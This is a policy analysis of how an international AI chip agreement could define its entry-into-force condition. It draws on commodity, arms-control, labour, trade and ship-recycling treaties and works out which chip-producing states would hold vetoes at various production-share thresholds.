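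The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, sets stricter limits on exports to non-parties for more dangerous chemicals. Parties may not send non-parties the most dangerous group, the weapons themselves and their closest precursors. For a second group, with some commercial uses, the Convention allowed three years of trade with non-parties under end-use certificates and banned it from April 2000. Parties may still export a third group, common industrial chemicals such as phosgene, to non-parties that certify a peaceful use.

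The phased ban gave chemical companies a reason to lobby for ratification. The US industry association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in sales, and the Senate approved the treaty days before it took effect. The Convention now has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined, and Israel has signed without ratifying. Egypt and Israel have chemical industries but have stayed out despite more than 25 years of the trade ban, because each sees the decision as a matter of security. Trade restrictions seem to work well on governments that have export industries to protect and no strong military reason to stay out. China's AI policy probably resembles the Egyptian and Israeli cases more than the South Korean one.

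### China's chip industry in late 2026

China is the hardest country to cut off, and US-led export controls have already restricted its supply for several years. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times, Chinese plants had at least 340 DUV machines by December 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The plants have no EUV machines, so they print fine details by exposing the same layer several times. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a US think tank, told Congress that all of Huawei's AI chips and all of China's HBM are made with ASML's immersion DUV machines.

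Making advanced chips this way is inefficient. The yield, or share of usable chips on a wafer, is only about 40%, against the usual 80%. Each wafer also takes 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours as at TSMC, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Together, these figures mean China needs three to four times as much machine time per working chip. Yields for its next process, at 5 nm, may be as low as 20%.

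Even so, lithography is probably not limiting Huawei's production at present. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that one immersion machine running nonstop could make 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7 nm wafer needs roughly 100 exposures, so the 90 or so machines that China bought in 2024 could in theory process about 2 million wafers a year. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million processor dies. At about 60 dies per wafer and a 40% yield, that requires fewer than 70,000 wafers. This leaves a wide margin, although real machines stop for repairs and also print phone chips and memory, and the plants need other scarce tools.

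Memory is the tighter limit. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* finds that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, although Huawei ships its own design without naming the manufacturer. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, plans to start limited production of HBM3E, the type that made up most HBM sales in mid-2026. Its yields have reached only 20–30%, according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026). SK Hynix achieves about 70%, so CXMT needs roughly two to three and a half times as many wafers for the same output. A source cited by CNews says the performance of CXMT's HBM3E is closer to that of the previous generation.

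CXMT made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and is building plants that could double its wafer capacity. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease as Chinese HBM output grows towards 2030. It estimates that until then, Huawei would produce about 1% as much AI computing power as Nvidia if it used only Chinese memory. The HBM chokepoint therefore exists, but it may last only three or four more years, which is close to the lower end of the replacement time estimated earlier.

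China's progress in chipmaking tools varies by type. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose from less than 10% in 2021 to more than 25% by 2026, according to Bernstein figures in the Hindustan Times. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* cites a Bernstein forecast of 52% by 2028. Lithography lags behind other tools. According to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026), Chinese firms planned to build five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the about 90 that China was importing each year.

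China is further from making its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had a working prototype, which ORF Middle East, a think tank, describes as not yet commercially viable. In 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source with an output of just over 15 watts. ASML has used 250-watt sources in volume production since 2018. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that Langdao seems to measure its output where the light forms, before the losses that ASML's figures take into account. Langdao expects to need another three to five years, and a complete machine also requires mirrors, stages and other components.

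Smuggling supplies China with some of the chips it cannot make. Epoch estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Ratification by the five chip-producing states would not close that route, so the agreement would also need customs cooperation from transit states, which could join as ordinary parties.

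### Retaliation through rare earths

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and many chipmaking tools. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan ran short of magnets. Meanwhile, the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted those restrictions in July as part of a deal under which China eased its own. In October China announced much broader controls, which covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, and then suspended them during a truce with the United States.

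China has already used one chokepoint to get another reopened. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that observers expect further limits on raw materials if a US bill, the MATCH Act, ends DUV sales and servicing. China also adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could be punished in China for obeying the law at home.

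An entry-into-force condition that names five states would make this threat more effective before the agreement takes effect, because China would need to frighten only one of them into delaying. A gradual measure might provoke China less. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing would be less likely to start another rare-earths crisis over a slow restriction on machines, which would have its main effect years later. For the same reason, drafters could phase in the ban, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, though this would also give buyers time to stockpile.

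Retaliation would also hurt China's economy, which Epoch estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US economy. This is one reason to expect limited retaliation and bargaining before a complete break in trade, though it does not make China likely to give in.

### Whether denial speeds up substitution

Critics of the export controls argue that every ban creates a protected market for Chinese suppliers. The Hindustan Times reports that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a Chinese firm called Shanghai Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and learn from their data. ASML would also lose income that pays for research, since China provided 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will look for ways around the chokepoints instead of following the path from DUV to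 EUV lithography.

The rise in local toolmakers' share fits this argument but does not prove it. Beijing was aiming for self-sufficiency in chips well before the broad US controls of October 2022, and it would have subsidised local firms in any case. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use imported machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out. The controls have probably sped up the drive for self-sufficiency, but it is hard to measure by how much, because nobody can observe what China would have done if it had been free to buy EUV machines.

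Supporters of controls reply that the gap matters more than the growth of Chinese production. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, figures it calls very aggressive. Even so, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. Epoch, which does not campaign for export controls, gets similar results. On this evidence, the controls have kept China far behind for several years, even if they have also encouraged Chinese suppliers.

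In CFR's scenario, Huawei's annual output rises fivefold in two years, and its share falls only because Nvidia's output grows faster. If an agreement stopped its members from expanding, Huawei's share would rise instead. Unlike today's controls, an AI agreement would let a state end the denial by joining and accepting inspections, which might give it less reason to spend heavily on substitutes. Denial could plausibly hold back a large non-party for some years and an importer without its own chip industry for much longer. If China stayed out for a decade, the parties would probably have to loosen their own limits or accept a much smaller lead.

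## Production-share conditions in commodity agreements

From the 1950s to the 1980s, governments concluded commodity agreements to steady the prices of tin, coffee, cocoa and natural rubber. Some set export quotas, which limited how much each member could sell. Others created a buffer stock, a fund that bought the product when its price was low and sold it when the price was high. Neither method works unless the members control most of the world's supply, and exporters had to deal with growing production outside the agreements. The drafters therefore included a production-share condition, under which an agreement entered into force only when the ratifying states held a stated share of trade. Some shipping, trade and arms treaties have similar conditions, but commodity agreements are the closest precedent for an AI agreement that restricts production.

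### Why a quota needs most of the producers

Members that want to defend a target price can sell only what outsiders leave to them:

members' sales = world demand at the target price − non-members' output

Suppose buyers want 200,000 tonnes of a metal a year at the target price. If outsiders produce 20,000 tonnes, the members can sell 180,000. The high price encourages the outsiders to expand, and once they produce 60,000 tonnes, the members have to cut their sales to 140,000 or let the price fall. Some members will then want to leave, because outsiders get the supported price without cutting anything, and each departure increases the burden on those that remain. A buffer stock can buy the extra 40,000 tonnes instead, but only until its money runs out.

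An exporter that ratified early and had to restrict its sales at once would lose business to its rivals. The production-share condition removed that risk, because the quotas would not bind a government until most of its competitors had ratified too.

### Four clauses and how long they took

The table shows the conditions in four agreements. Entry into force can be definitive or provisional. Provisional entry means that governments apply the agreement before all the necessary ratifications are complete.

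| Agreement | Minimum number of states | Minimum share | Basis of the shares | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, 1962 | 20 exporters and 10 importers | 80% of exports and 80% of imports | 1961 trade, in Annex D | 9 months (provisional); 15 months (definitive) |
| Rubber, 1979 | None | For provisional entry, 65% of net exports and 65% of net imports | Fixed shares in Annexes A and B | Just over 12 months (provisional) |
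| Tropical timber, 2006 | 12 producers and 10 consumers | 60% of producers' votes and 60% of imports | Votes in Annex A; 2005 imports of the consumers in Annex B | 5 years and 10 months (definitive) |
| Cocoa, 2010 | 5 exporters | 80% of exports and 60% of imports | Fixed shares in Annexes A and B | About 27 months, and only through a special meeting |

A share condition can make a state a required party without naming it. This happens whenever:

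state's share > 100% − required share

With a threshold of 80%, any state that holds more than 20% can block the agreement. According to Annex D of the *International Coffee Agreement, 1962* (United Nations, 1962), Brazil had 39.2% of exports in 1961 and the United States had 51.7% of imports. The threshold clause names neither country, but the agreement could not enter into force without both. The United Nations recorded its definitive entry into force on 27 December 1963, the day the United States deposited its ratification. The thirteen importers that had ratified by then held 82.3% of imports, or 30.6% without the United States.

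The required number of states also mattered. On 26 December, Madagascar, whose quota was less than 2% of the total, became the twentieth exporter to ratify. But its absence would have caused only a short delay, since Ecuador ratified four days later. A minimum number of states gives small exporters some influence over the timing, but a state needs a large share to have a veto.

Brazil and the United States lost that veto once the agreement was running. No member could hold more than 400 of the 1,000 votes in its group, and after repeated votes the council could adopt a proposal over the objection of a single exporter or importer. By contrast, MIRI's later draft treaty gives the United States and China vetoes only in its council.

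The drafters fixed the shares in an annex so that the depositary only had to add up percentages. This avoids disputes about the latest statistics, but old figures can misrepresent a changing industry. The *International Cocoa Agreement, 1980* (United Nations, 1980) used average exports over the seasons from 1975/76 to 1978/79, which put Ghana first with 26.35%, ahead of Ivory Coast with 22.52%. In 1978/79 alone, however, Ivory Coast exported 325,000 tonnes, a 28% share, while Ghana exported 240,000.

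Drafters must also define the total from which the shares are calculated. The coffee agreement used total exports. The 1979 rubber agreement counted only exports from countries that took part in the negotiating conference (FCDO 1983). If the drafters of an AI agreement copied that rule and did not invite Taiwan, Taiwan's foundries would not count toward the total. The agreement could then meet an 80% test while leaving out most of the world's advanced chip production.

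Lower thresholds did not make agreements start sooner. The *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (United Nations, 2006) needed only 60% on each side but took the longest of the four to start. Its producers' votes depend on region and forest area as well as exports, and it sets no quotas. Governments also had little reason to hurry, because they had kept the previous timber agreement in force. Coffee exporters faced falling incomes and had a good reason to ratify quickly. An AI agreement would have no predecessor to keep in force in the meantime, and most chip producers would not have the prospect of higher income as a reason to ratify quickly.

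### When too few states ratify

Commodity agreements usually had two fallbacks. The first was provisional entry, which was easier to achieve. Under the coffee agreement, a government could count towards the same 80% by promising to seek ratification as quickly as its constitution allowed. This brought the agreement into operation on 1 July 1963, almost six months before definitive entry. Later agreements lowered the threshold itself. According to the United Nations, the 1995 rubber agreement required 80% of exports and imports for definitive entry but only 75% for provisional entry.

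A commodity agreement can operate provisionally for years. The *International Cocoa Agreement, 1975* (United Nations, 1975) did so for more than two years before it entered into force definitively in November 1978.

If the lower threshold was not met either, the governments that had consented could meet and put the agreement into force among themselves, as cocoa governments did in London in September 2012. The *Report of the meeting convened pursuant to article 57, paragraph 3* (2012) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, shows that six exporting countries had consented to the 2010 agreement, one more than necessary. However, they accounted for only 43.17% of exports instead of the required 80%, and the consenting importers accounted for 54.90% of imports instead of 60%.

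The governments at the meeting nevertheless decided unanimously to put the agreement into force. They could not even count all six exporters, because Gabon and Guinea had sent no delegates. Brazil, Indonesia and Cameroon had signed but not finished their domestic procedures, and their representatives promised to try to finish them soon.

Starting the 2010 agreement with so little of the market did little harm because it had no export quotas or buffer stock and mainly supported cooperation, statistics and sustainable farming. Missing members mattered more for the 1980 cocoa agreement, which did have a buffer stock. Governments used the same kind of meeting to start it in August 1981, although neither Ivory Coast, the leading producer, nor the United States, the leading consumer, had joined, according to the Union of International Associations. The buffer stock soon ran short of money and failed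 to raise prices to the agreed minimum.

Ivory Coast's absence was probably not the only reason the earlier cocoa agreement got into trouble, since the next one did too, with Ivory Coast as a member. In 1988, when the country grew 29% of the world's cocoa, its agriculture minister said he did not expect the cocoa organisation to survive, and prices fell to a 12-year low, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Price Support Pact Shaky*. Even with the largest producer included, the members could not afford to defend the agreement's price.

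The 1995 rubber agreement came much closer to meeting its condition. By February 1997, governments with 97.3% of exports had consented, but consenting importers accounted for only 73.5% of imports, just below the 75% needed for provisional entry. Governments meeting in Geneva put the agreement into force anyway (United Nations, 1997). The 1979 rubber agreement had required only 65%, which the same importers would have met.

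These meetings weaken the veto that a share condition creates, because the other governments can start without a large producer that refuses to ratify. But a quota can then take effect when the members control too little of the supply for it to work. UNCTAD's report describes a useful compromise in which the willing governments could put the cocoa agreement into force "in whole or in part". A similar clause in an AI agreement could let a small group start chip registration and inspections, while production limits would take effect only once the full threshold was met.

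### The Sixth International Tin Agreement

Tin had a longer record of control than most commodities. *IC 8860 Operation Of The International Tin Agreement* (Witzig, 1981), a study for the US Bureau of Mines, describes five consecutive five-year agreements, beginning in 1956, that relied on a buffer stock and export controls. The United States, a large consumer with a strategic stockpile of tin, joined only the fifth, in 1976.

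Tin rose from $3,700 a ton in 1972 to $16,700 in 1981–82, according to The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*. The higher prices benefited members of the agreement and anyone else who could mine tin. Brazil, which did not belong to the agreement, became an important producer and could sell as much as it liked.

Relations between tin producers and consumers were already poor before the sixth agreement began. Multinational Monitor's *Tin Producers and Buyers Battle on the International Market* (1982) reports that at a meeting in London in March 1982, Malaysia's minister for primary industries accused the United States of flooding the market with surplus tin from its stockpile. The United States mined little tin, but its stockpile allowed it to act as a large supplier, which a test based only on current production would not have shown.

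The sixth tin agreement entered into force provisionally in July 1982. The United States, Brazil and China stayed out, and Bolivia, a traditional exporter, left the tin council that year. The agreement therefore had to support the world price without the largest consumer and with several important producers free to expand output.

The sixth tin agreement also started with a large surplus. According to SUNS (1987), a news service on trade and development, the fifth agreement's buffer stock held 49,385 tonnes, of which 27,666 passed to the sixth. The buffer stock manager kept buying tin to hold up the price, while export controls restricted members' sales. Both measures helped non-members, which received the supported price and faced no controls. As non-members sold more, the manager had to buy more, increasingly with borrowed money.

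The scheme ran out of money on 24 October 1985, when the manager, Pieter de Koning, told the London Metal Exchange that he could no longer meet his obligations. *The Collapse of Tin* (McFadden, 2017) reports that the tin council had used up its cash reserves and borrowed more than £900 million. At the price just before the collapse, about £8,900 a tonne, that sum would have bought some 100,000 tonnes, more than three times what the agreement had inherited. The price then fell 38%, to about £5,500, which cut the value of the stockpile. The member governments did not agree to rescue the council, and its creditors went to court.

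Thousands of miners lost their jobs in Bolivia, Cornwall, Indonesia and Thailand. The remaining producers later tried to limit exports through their own association, but The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut* reports that Brazil and China, which together produced around 40% of the world's tin, were not members. Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* finds that sales from those two countries did much to make the limits ineffective.

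Non-members were an important cause of the collapse, but demand for tin had also been falling for years, and the council had tried to hold the price above what the market would support. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement (1986)*, an article in the IDS Bulletin, concludes that commodity agreements need both realistic prices and control over a high proportion of production. A stricter entry-into-force condition would not have corrected the price, but it could have dealt with the problem of non-member production, either by keeping the agreement from starting or by putting more pressure on Brazil and the United States to join.

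Later negotiators became more cautious. The successor to the 1979 rubber agreement needed 75% of exports and imports to enter into force provisionally, up from 65%. Reuters' *Commodity Pacts More Oriented Towards Market*, a survey of commodity agreements after the tin collapse, found that consuming countries wanted rules to stop non-members' exports from undermining an agreement. The higher rubber threshold is consistent with that concern, but the survey does not show that the concern caused it.

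### How well the comparison fits chips

Chip production is far more concentrated than coffee or tin production. The coffee agreement needed at least twenty exporting countries, whereas Taiwan alone would meet an 80% test based on TSMC's share of the most advanced logic wafers. That test would let an agreement take effect without the countries that make high-bandwidth memory or lithography machines. A production-share condition for chips would therefore need a minimum number of states as well, or separate tests for several production steps.

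Outsiders would also find it harder to expand production of advanced AI chips than of tin. Brazil had its own ore, and tin-producing members could not stop it from buying mining equipment. A new chip producer would depend for years on machines, materials and memory from states that would be parties to the agreement. The danger is much closer to the tin case if the non-party already has working plants, as South Korea does, or is building a complete supply chain, as China is.

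Commodity agreements also gave producers a better reason to join than an AI agreement would. Exporters agreed to sell less in return for a higher price, so a successful quota could raise their total income. Limits on chip production might raise the price of each chip too, but an agreement that also restricts AI training would reduce what buyers are willing to pay. TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML would probably lose sales, and their governments would have to ratify for safety or for relations with allies. The quick start of the coffee agreement is therefore weak evidence of how long an AI agreement would take.

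The level of control needed also differs. Tin exporters could tolerate a few small outsiders because 5% of world output had only a modest effect on the price. But 5% of the chips that the world may add in 2026 would be about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, and less than a hundredth of them could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft in little more than a day. An agreement that covers a high percentage of world production may therefore slow the industry as a whole but not prevent a dangerous training run. The drafters would also have to consider how many chips outsiders could make and, as the American tin stockpile suggests, how many they already had.

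### Whether chip buyers should count

Three of the four conditions in the table set a separate share for importers, and the timber agreement does the same under the term "consumers". Importers had a practical role in the coffee agreement because exporters could limit their own sales, but only importers could refuse coffee from countries outside the agreement.

The coffee agreement could enter into force with members representing 80% of exports, but Article 45 protected it by restricting imports from non-members if members represented less than 95% of 1961 exports three months later. Each member then had to limit its annual imports from non-members to the average of the previous three years, unless the council postponed the rule. Members also had to refuse coffee from other members if it came without a certificate of origin.

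The United States had reasons to take on these duties even though it grew little coffee. In its report on the implementing legislation, the Senate Finance Committee argued that steadier prices would help American consumers and support the Alliance for Progress, the US aid programme for Latin America. The US coffee industry was also in favour.

An equivalent rule for chips would bar parties from buying AI chips from non-party factories or accepting chips without a record of their origin. The rule could take away most of the customers of a foundry outside the agreement. Customs officers in transit states could check the same records.

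Counting buyers towards entry into force is less useful. On Epoch's sales figures, requiring buyers with 80% of purchases to join would give a veto to the United States, which would already have one as a chip producer, but not to China. China accounts for about a tenth of the total, so a threshold above 90% would give it a veto too. That might be sensible if the agreement could not work without China, but it would also let China stop the other states from starting a scheme partly meant to restrict its chip supply.

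Chip buyers' shares can also change much faster than coffee importers' shares. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so a new group of data centres could make an annex out of date before the parliaments had voted. Companies also rent computing power across borders, so the country that imports a chip may not be the one that uses it. It would be simpler to leave buyers out of the entry-into-force condition and apply the import obligations to every party from the day the agreement takes effect.

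## Naming the required states or defining them by production

If an entry-into-force condition leaves out chip buyers, drafters still have to specify which states count as producers. They can name the states in a closed list, or they can use a production test, which sets a threshold and has the depositary determine, as ratifications arrive, whether the ratifying states have reached it. They can also combine the two in a frozen list by applying a test once, before signature, and naming the resulting states in an annex that stays the same even if production later changes.

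For a chip agreement, a closed list could read:

> This Agreement enters into force 90 days after Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States have all deposited instruments of ratification.

A production test could read:

> This Agreement enters into force 90 days after the ratifying states together hold at least 80% of world capacity for each production step listed in Annex A. The depositary calculates their shares from the most recent certified data.

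And a frozen list could read:

> This Agreement enters into force 90 days after every state in Annex B has deposited an instrument of ratification. Annex B names each state that held more than 20% of world capacity in any production step in Annex A on 31 December 2026. Later changes in capacity do not alter Annex B.

Since any state with more than 20% of a step can block an 80% test, the production test and the frozen list would require the same states at signature and diverge only as production moved. (Taiwan's legal status makes all three clauses harder to word than this, since "state" may not cover it.)

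Treaties on nuclear tests, shipping and trade have used similar conditions:

| Treaty | Condition | Adopted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | All 44 states that met a reactor criterion in 1996 | 1996 | Not in force |
| Seafarers' wages conventions | Nine states from a list, plus shipping tonnage | 1946, 1949 and 1958 | Never in force |
| Hong Kong ship-recycling convention | 15 states, 40% of the world fleet, and recycling capacity | 2009 | In force since June 2025 |
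| Information Technology Agreement | About 90% of world trade in the goods | December 1996 | Condition met in March 1997 |

The two agreements that relied only on numbers took effect, and the treaties that named states did not. But their subjects differ so much that this is weak evidence of the effect of the clause's form.

### The test-ban treaty's reactor criterion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, which ThePrint quotes, it enters into force 180 days after every state listed in its Annex 2 has ratified it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains how negotiators chose the 44 states on that list. Several nuclear powers insisted that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and three "threshold" states (India, Israel and Pakistan) had to ratify. Other negotiators would not accept a list that seemed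 arbitrary or contained only those eight.

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty used a formula to define the list of required states. A state is on the list if it belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and had a reactor according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) April 1996 list of power reactors or December 1995 list of research reactors. The negotiators chose these neutral-looking criteria to produce names that some of them had already demanded. The Conference had decided to admit Israel and other new members on 17 June, so a date one day later included all eight states.

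The negotiators also had to keep Yugoslavia off the list. It still had a seat at the Conference, but governments disagreed about whether the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia had inherited that seat, and listing the country might have implied recognition. The negotiators therefore added the requirement that listed states had participated in the 1996 session, from which all the claimants were barred. Including Taiwan would raise the same fear of recognition, but a chip agreement could hardly leave it out.

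The reactor criterion was a loose proxy for nuclear weapons. It gave a veto to 36 states beyond the original eight, including Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire. An equally loose criterion for chips, such as "every state with a chip factory", would make Germany, Ireland, Singapore, Malaysia and China required parties too.

Thirty years later, 178 states have ratified the treaty, according to a declaration on the Japanese Foreign Ministry's website, but they include only 35 of the 44 on the list. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the nine that are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia has revoked its ratification.

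Six of those nine are among the eight states that some nuclear powers wanted to require from the start, so a closed list of eight would also have failed. The reactor criterion added three more holdouts: Egypt, Iran and North Korea, the last of which is the only state to have tested a nuclear weapon this century. The main obstacle has been the demand that every nuclear power join, whatever form the clause took. There is a good reason for that demand, since a test ban would do little without the states that test, and a drafter who requires all the main chip producers can give a similar one.

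The treaty has had some effect even though it is not in force. The CTBTO (2026), which prepares the treaty's verification system, credits it with creating a powerful norm against nuclear testing. But states can abandon a norm more easily than an obligation, and late in 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume tests.

### A list that gave nobody a veto

A treaty can name a closed list of states and require only some of them to ratify. The International Labour Organization (ILO) took this approach in three conventions on seafarers' wages, hours and crew sizes. The *Convention concerning wages, hours of work on board ship and manning (revised)* (1949) needed ratification by nine states from a named list, and so did the 1958 version.

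The 1958 convention, reprinted in the Dutch treaty series as *Verdrag betreffende de gages, de arbeidsduur aan boord en de bemanningssterkte (herzien)* (Tractatenblad, 1964), required nine ratifications from a list of 27 states. At least five of the ratifying states had to have a million tons of shipping each, and together the ratifying states needed 15 million tons. The convention's stated purpose for these conditions was to encourage early ratification, presumably because a state could commit itself without fear of being bound alone.

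By 1964 only Sweden, Guatemala and Mexico had ratified, and of these, only Sweden was on the list. Even Sweden had made its ratification conditional on the convention taking effect for West Germany and the Netherlands, and had opted out of the part on wages. The number of listed states that ratified never reached nine, and the ILO closed the convention to new ratifications in 2002.

No state could have blocked the 1958 convention alone, so a veto cannot explain the failure. Competition seems a more likely cause, because the convention set a minimum wage of £16 or $64 a month, and shipowners in a state that applied it would have had higher costs than rivals elsewhere. Liberia and Panama, which register many foreign-owned ships, were not among the 27. Their tonnage would have counted towards the total if they had ratified, but the condition did not require either to join.

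An AI agreement could use the same kind of quorum by requiring any four of the five chip producers to join before it takes effect. That would remove each state's veto, but it would also let the agreement start without South Korea, which could keep making complete AI chips for some time with its existing plants. A quorum is safer when the listed states can replace one another, as shipping nations largely can.

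### The Information Technology Agreement

The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 abolished tariffs on computers, telecoms equipment, semiconductors and the machines that make them. It used a share of world trade, instead of a list of required states, to decide whether enough governments had joined. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), the participants would go ahead if governments with "approximately 90 per cent" of world trade in these goods had accepted by 1 April 1997. The WTO secretariat would calculate the share from the latest data.

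The 90% threshold was a response to free-riding, according to *Information Technology Agreement (ITA)*, a presentation by Tang, a WTO official. WTO members have to extend tariff cuts to all other members, so an exporter could stay out of the agreement, keep its own tariffs and still sell duty-free to the participants. A chip agreement has a comparable problem if a producer that stays out becomes a haven.

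The 29 governments that began the agreement in December 1996 had about 83% of world trade in the goods it covered. Raghavan (1997), in *ITP pact nets less than 90% 'threshold'*, reported on 1 February that they were still short of 90% and that Malaysia, with nearly 5.5% of the trade, was expected to join. He attributed the high threshold mainly to the European Community. On 26 March the participants agreed that they had met the threshold. They then numbered 40 and had 92.5% of the trade, according to the WTO's *Elimination of tariffs on computer products by year 2000 agreed* (1997).

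Malaysia could not have delayed the agreement for long. Without it the share would have been about 87%, and the declaration allowed participants that fell "somewhat short" to go ahead after considering who had joined. The participants would have decided for themselves whether 87% was close enough. This freedom is useful in a tariff agreement, where starting without a few exporters does little harm. It would be risky in an agreement that limits AI training, because political pressure to begin could lead the parties to accept a shortfall large enough to leave out a major chip producer.

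The large traders were in a much stronger position because each had a share above 10%, which gave it a veto even though the agreement did not name it. Brazil and the United States had the same power under the coffee agreement. By Tang's figures, the European Union had 31.0% of 1996 exports, the United States 19.8% and Japan 14.9%. If imports are included, the shares are about 33%, 21% and 11%.

As with the coffee agreement, the quick start is poor evidence that chip controls would start quickly, because the participants expected cheaper components and larger markets, and many already had low tariffs.

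### How the ship-recycling test was met

The Hong Kong convention sets safety and environmental rules for breaking up old ships. Its drafters needed both the states where ships are registered and the states where they are scrapped, so they wrote a separate test for each group. The ratifying states had to hold 40% of the world's merchant fleet by gross tonnage, and their recycling capacity had to equal at least 3% of their own combined fleet.

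Bangladesh and Liberia acceded on the same day, 26 June 2023, and completed the condition. A notice from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which Maritime Cook Islands' *Entry into force of the Hong Kong Convention 2009* (2024) reproduces, gives the figures for every ratifying state. They make it possible to calculate what would have happened if only one of the two had joined:

| Ratifying states | Share of world fleet (40% needed) | Recycling capacity as a share of their own fleet (3% needed) |
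|---|---|---|
| The 20 earlier states | 29.9% | 2.97% |
| With Bangladesh only | 30.1% | 5.04% |
| With Liberia only | 45.6% | 1.95% |
| With both | 45.8% | 3.31% |

Liberia has a huge fleet and recycles nothing. Its ratification alone would have met the fleet test but pushed the recycling figure further below 3%, because the recycling test measures capacity against the ratifying states' own fleet, which grew by half when Liberia joined. A chip test that used the parties' purchases or installed chips as its baseline would have the same defect.

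Like Bangladesh and Liberia, Panama and India could each have prevented entry into force that day by staying out. The fleet share would have fallen to 30.2% without Panama, and the recycling figure would have been 1.64% without India.

The required recycling capacity also rose while governments were deciding. For states with exactly 40% of the world fleet, it increased from 12.5 million tons in 2011 to 17.2 million in 2020, according to the IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021). The same document shows that five countries had done an average of 98% of the world's ship recycling. Two of them, China and Pakistan, had not joined when the convention met its condition, so the drafters' decision not to name states gave the convention some flexibility. Meeting the condition still took 14 years, and the convention entered into force two years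 later.

### Who could block a chip agreement

As in the coffee agreement, a state can block alone if its share exceeds 100% minus the threshold, which is 40% at a threshold of 60%, 20% at 80% and 10% at 90%. The table applies this rule to the market shares used earlier, with each company's production counted for its home state. In HBM, South Korea therefore has about 82% and the United States 18%.

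| Production step | Who can block at 60% | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| HBM | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea, United States |

A treaty threshold of 60% or 80% for each production step would have the same effect as naming Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Each of them alone meets the 80% threshold for one step, so the agreement could enter into force with only those three. A 90% threshold would also require the United States, but only because of Micron.

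Japan is missing at every threshold because none of the three steps depends on it. A drafter who wanted to include Japan could add photoresist, where Japanese firms dominate. At 80%, adding American chip design software would probably bring in the United States. The drafter would then have a five-part test with the same effect as the closed list. The test-ban negotiators worked the same way when they picked a membership date and a set of reactor lists.

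A production threshold that in effect picks out particular states may still be easier to accept than a list of names. Governments can defend it as a rule about capacity, and it also covers any state that later becomes a major producer. But anyone who subtracts each state's share from total production can see which states hold a veto when the agreement opens for signature.

The threshold should also depend on how many chips the parties can tolerate non-parties making:

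required share = 1 − (tolerated outside output ÷ world output)

About 25 million H100-equivalents are expected to be produced in 2026. If the parties could tolerate non-parties making 250,000 of them, they would need to control 99% of at least one indispensable production step. An 80% threshold for HBM could be met by South Korea without the United States, which would leave Micron's 18% share outside the agreement. That is enough memory for roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents a year. The thresholds used in coffee and shipping agreements are thus much too low to deny chips to non-parties, but a 99% threshold would let even a small supplier block the agreement.

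### One combined index or several thresholds

Drafters could try to simplify the test by averaging each state's shares of the production steps into one index. This example assumes that South Korea and the United States each have 5% of leading-edge fabrication. It compares equal weights with weights of 60% for fabrication, 10% for EUV machines and 30% for HBM. The unequal weights might reflect buyers' higher spending on chips and memory.

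| State | Fabrication | EUV machines | HBM | Index with equal weights | Index with 60/10/30 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 90% | 0% | 0% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Netherlands | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| South Korea | 5% | 0% | 82% | 29.0% | 27.6% |
| United States | 5% | 0% | 18% | 7.7% | 8.4% |

With equal weights and a 60% threshold, no state has a veto. Taiwan and the Netherlands together reach 63.3%, so the agreement could enter into force without any HBM producer as a party. With an 80% threshold, the equal-weight index requires the same three states as separate thresholds would.

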